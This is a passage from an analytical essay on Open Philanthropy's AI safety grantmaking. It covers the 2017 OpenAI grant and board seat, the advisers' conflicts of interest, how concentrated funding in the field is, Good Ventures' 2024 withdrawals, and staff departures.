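The 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, was 60 times as large as the first grant to MIRI. It provided $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

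Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the size of its grant to OpenAI. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead so hard that it preferred being well placed to react to events over backing any particular line of research. The high stakes increased this grant much more than they had increased its support for MIRI, although MIRI's supporters could also say that its work might prove crucial. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work hard to judge, but it could at least check that OpenAI had talented staff and was doing leading research.

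When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out to be dangerous. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected some to arise and thought the two organisations' different assumptions would make their discussions more useful.

The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both advisers had also been among the four who reviewed MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy said it relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the organisations that best fitted its criteria.

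This does not show that anyone acted improperly, and Christiano was in fact the adviser who liked MIRI's work most. But the doubts about MIRI and the confidence in OpenAI came partly from the same small circle, and a funder should not count friends who share a house as several independent perspectives. The funder still lacked independent opinions, even though disclosure lets outsiders discount the advisers' views.

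Critics have since argued that the grant gave money and respectability to an organisation that sped up the race to build powerful AI. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and the Amodeis later left and helped to found a competitor, Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, but that counts in the grant's favour only if the partnership made OpenAI safer, and counts against it if the partnership mainly made OpenAI stronger.

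The money probably changed little, since OpenAI had other substantial sources of funding. The effects of the endorsement and the board seat are much harder to judge. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Those were the right questions, but OpenAI's later conduct is not enough to answer them, because nobody knows what it would have done with a different director.

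### Rival views within AI safety

Both organisations were run by people who already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Open Philanthropy spent much less on people who doubted those dangers. It paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's work with sceptics and offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind, less than half of its first grant to MIRI. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because someone who thinks AI will be safe has few safety projects to propose. Open Philanthropy also supports a more optimistic view of technology elsewhere in its budget. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes how it funds work to speed up science and technology while trying to reduce the risks.

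Berger now describes a "diversified approach" to AI, which means supporting work that seems good across many futures, without a single theory of how to make AI go well. Independent testing did well in the invented case with three accounts of AI for the same reason. But this standard favours moderate projects. A campaign for an international treaty might be essential if AI is fast and dangerous, and nearly useless or even harmful otherwise. A funder who requires every grant to look good in most futures will tend to reject such a campaign, even if she thinks the dangerous future is quite likely. To support rival views, she also has to make some grants that she would regret if her own view were correct.

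### A field with one main funder

Open Philanthropy's preferences matter more because no other philanthropic funder has given nearly as much. McAleese estimates that in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million to AI safety, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave $4 million. Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million was about 79% of the three funders' total. For 2025, public grant records and funders' statements suggest that Open Philanthropy gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the main philanthropic funders spent, or a little over 70%. These are shares of philanthropic funding only and exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

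Concentrated funding is harmful mainly because every funder has blind spots. Suppose each funder mistakenly rejects 30% of good projects. With only one funder, 30% of good projects get no funding. Five funders who make their mistakes independently would all reject the same good project only about 0.2% of the time. Researchers may also choose topics they think the main funder likes, and then it never sees the proposals it would have rejected.

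A donor list can make a field's funding look more diverse than it is. The safety research group FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) among the main supporters. But CSET began with a five-year grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest AI grant it recommended in 2018.

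Open Philanthropy's defenders can reply that it became dominant because few others wanted to fund this work, and that good projects would have gone without money if it had given less. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it should have spent less, but a weaker one to the complaint, made publicly by at least one grantee, that it declined to fund programmes meant to attract other donors and discouraged people from building them. However, a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would not have been very independent until those donors arrived.

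### What the donors and staff changed

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024 it withdrew from several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had recommended. Good Ventures said that this work made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its leaders had stretched themselves too thin and wanted to support a smaller set of strategies they felt more committed to. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

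The withdrawal affected work on farmed invertebrates, wild animals and whether digital minds could matter morally. Rethink Priorities had relied on this money for much of its research on shrimp and insects. According to *Has your organisation lost funding*, another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

The sums were small, but the cuts fell on unusual ideas, which diversification was supposed to protect. Karnofsky's imaginary negotiators agree to share their money before they know who will have it, but real donors already have the money and are bound by no such agreement. They can also change their minds again, as Good Ventures did in 2025 when it became willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy.

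Open Philanthropy responded by looking for other donors. Berger (2025) also explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving its founders wanted. The new name, Coefficient Giving, reflected the organisation's plan to work with many donors, but Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths of the money the organisation directed in 2025. More donors should make the field less vulnerable to one couple's preferences, but Berger expects a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution as the organisation works with more of them.

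Some of the new money in 2026 comes through other organisations. EA Funds, which pools donations, is launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation each seem likely to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI work. Their grants would reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, although researchers who study the dangers of OpenAI's products might hesitate to rely on a foundation that owns a large stake in the company.

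MIRI's dependence on a single donor has been slow to fade. When it opened its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) explained that it had turned from technical research to warning the public about superintelligent AI. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was about 61% of the combined total, close to the share of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy had covered in 2020. MIRI names Moskovitz as the donor, not Coefficient Giving, so the gift does not show that Coefficient Giving's worldview process had come to favour MIRI.

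Many of the people who shaped the organisation's thinking about AI have also left. Karnofsky, whose last role was director of AI strategy, went first to the think tank Carnegie California, according to Open Philanthropy (2024), and joined Anthropic in early 2025. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. His reasons for joining OpenAI's board would also support working at Anthropic, since people worried about AI may have the most influence at the companies building it. But the move strengthened the ties between AI companies and the people who had decided how to fund scrutiny of them. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith left in 2025. Berger says the organisation may rebuild its AI research team and now needs researchers who can turn general ideas about AI into grant plans.

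These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of worldview diversification. It was the policy in both 2024 and 2025, so it cannot alone explain why technical safety spending more than tripled between those years. If that spending had only kept pace with the organisation's total, it would have risen from $46 million to about $70 million. Something else must explain most of the $87 million increase beyond that. Berger points to progress in AI, and admits that people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. A funder that did not use worldview diversification could have responded to the same evidence in the same way.

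The policy probably had more influence on what the organisation continued to fund. While its chief executive grew more worried about AI, it started new funds for economic growth and kept supporting global health and farm animal welfare. Berger says that some budget decisions still force a choice between worldviews. Karnofsky explained that the organisation had chosen to rely on the judgement of a few people, so even in those decisions the policy's influence is hard to separate from theirs.

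In March 2026 Berger expected nearly every fund to have a larger budget that year, but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically. The AI teams had too few grant-makers to both expand support for existing groups and help create new ones, and he preferred long-term growth if they had to choose.
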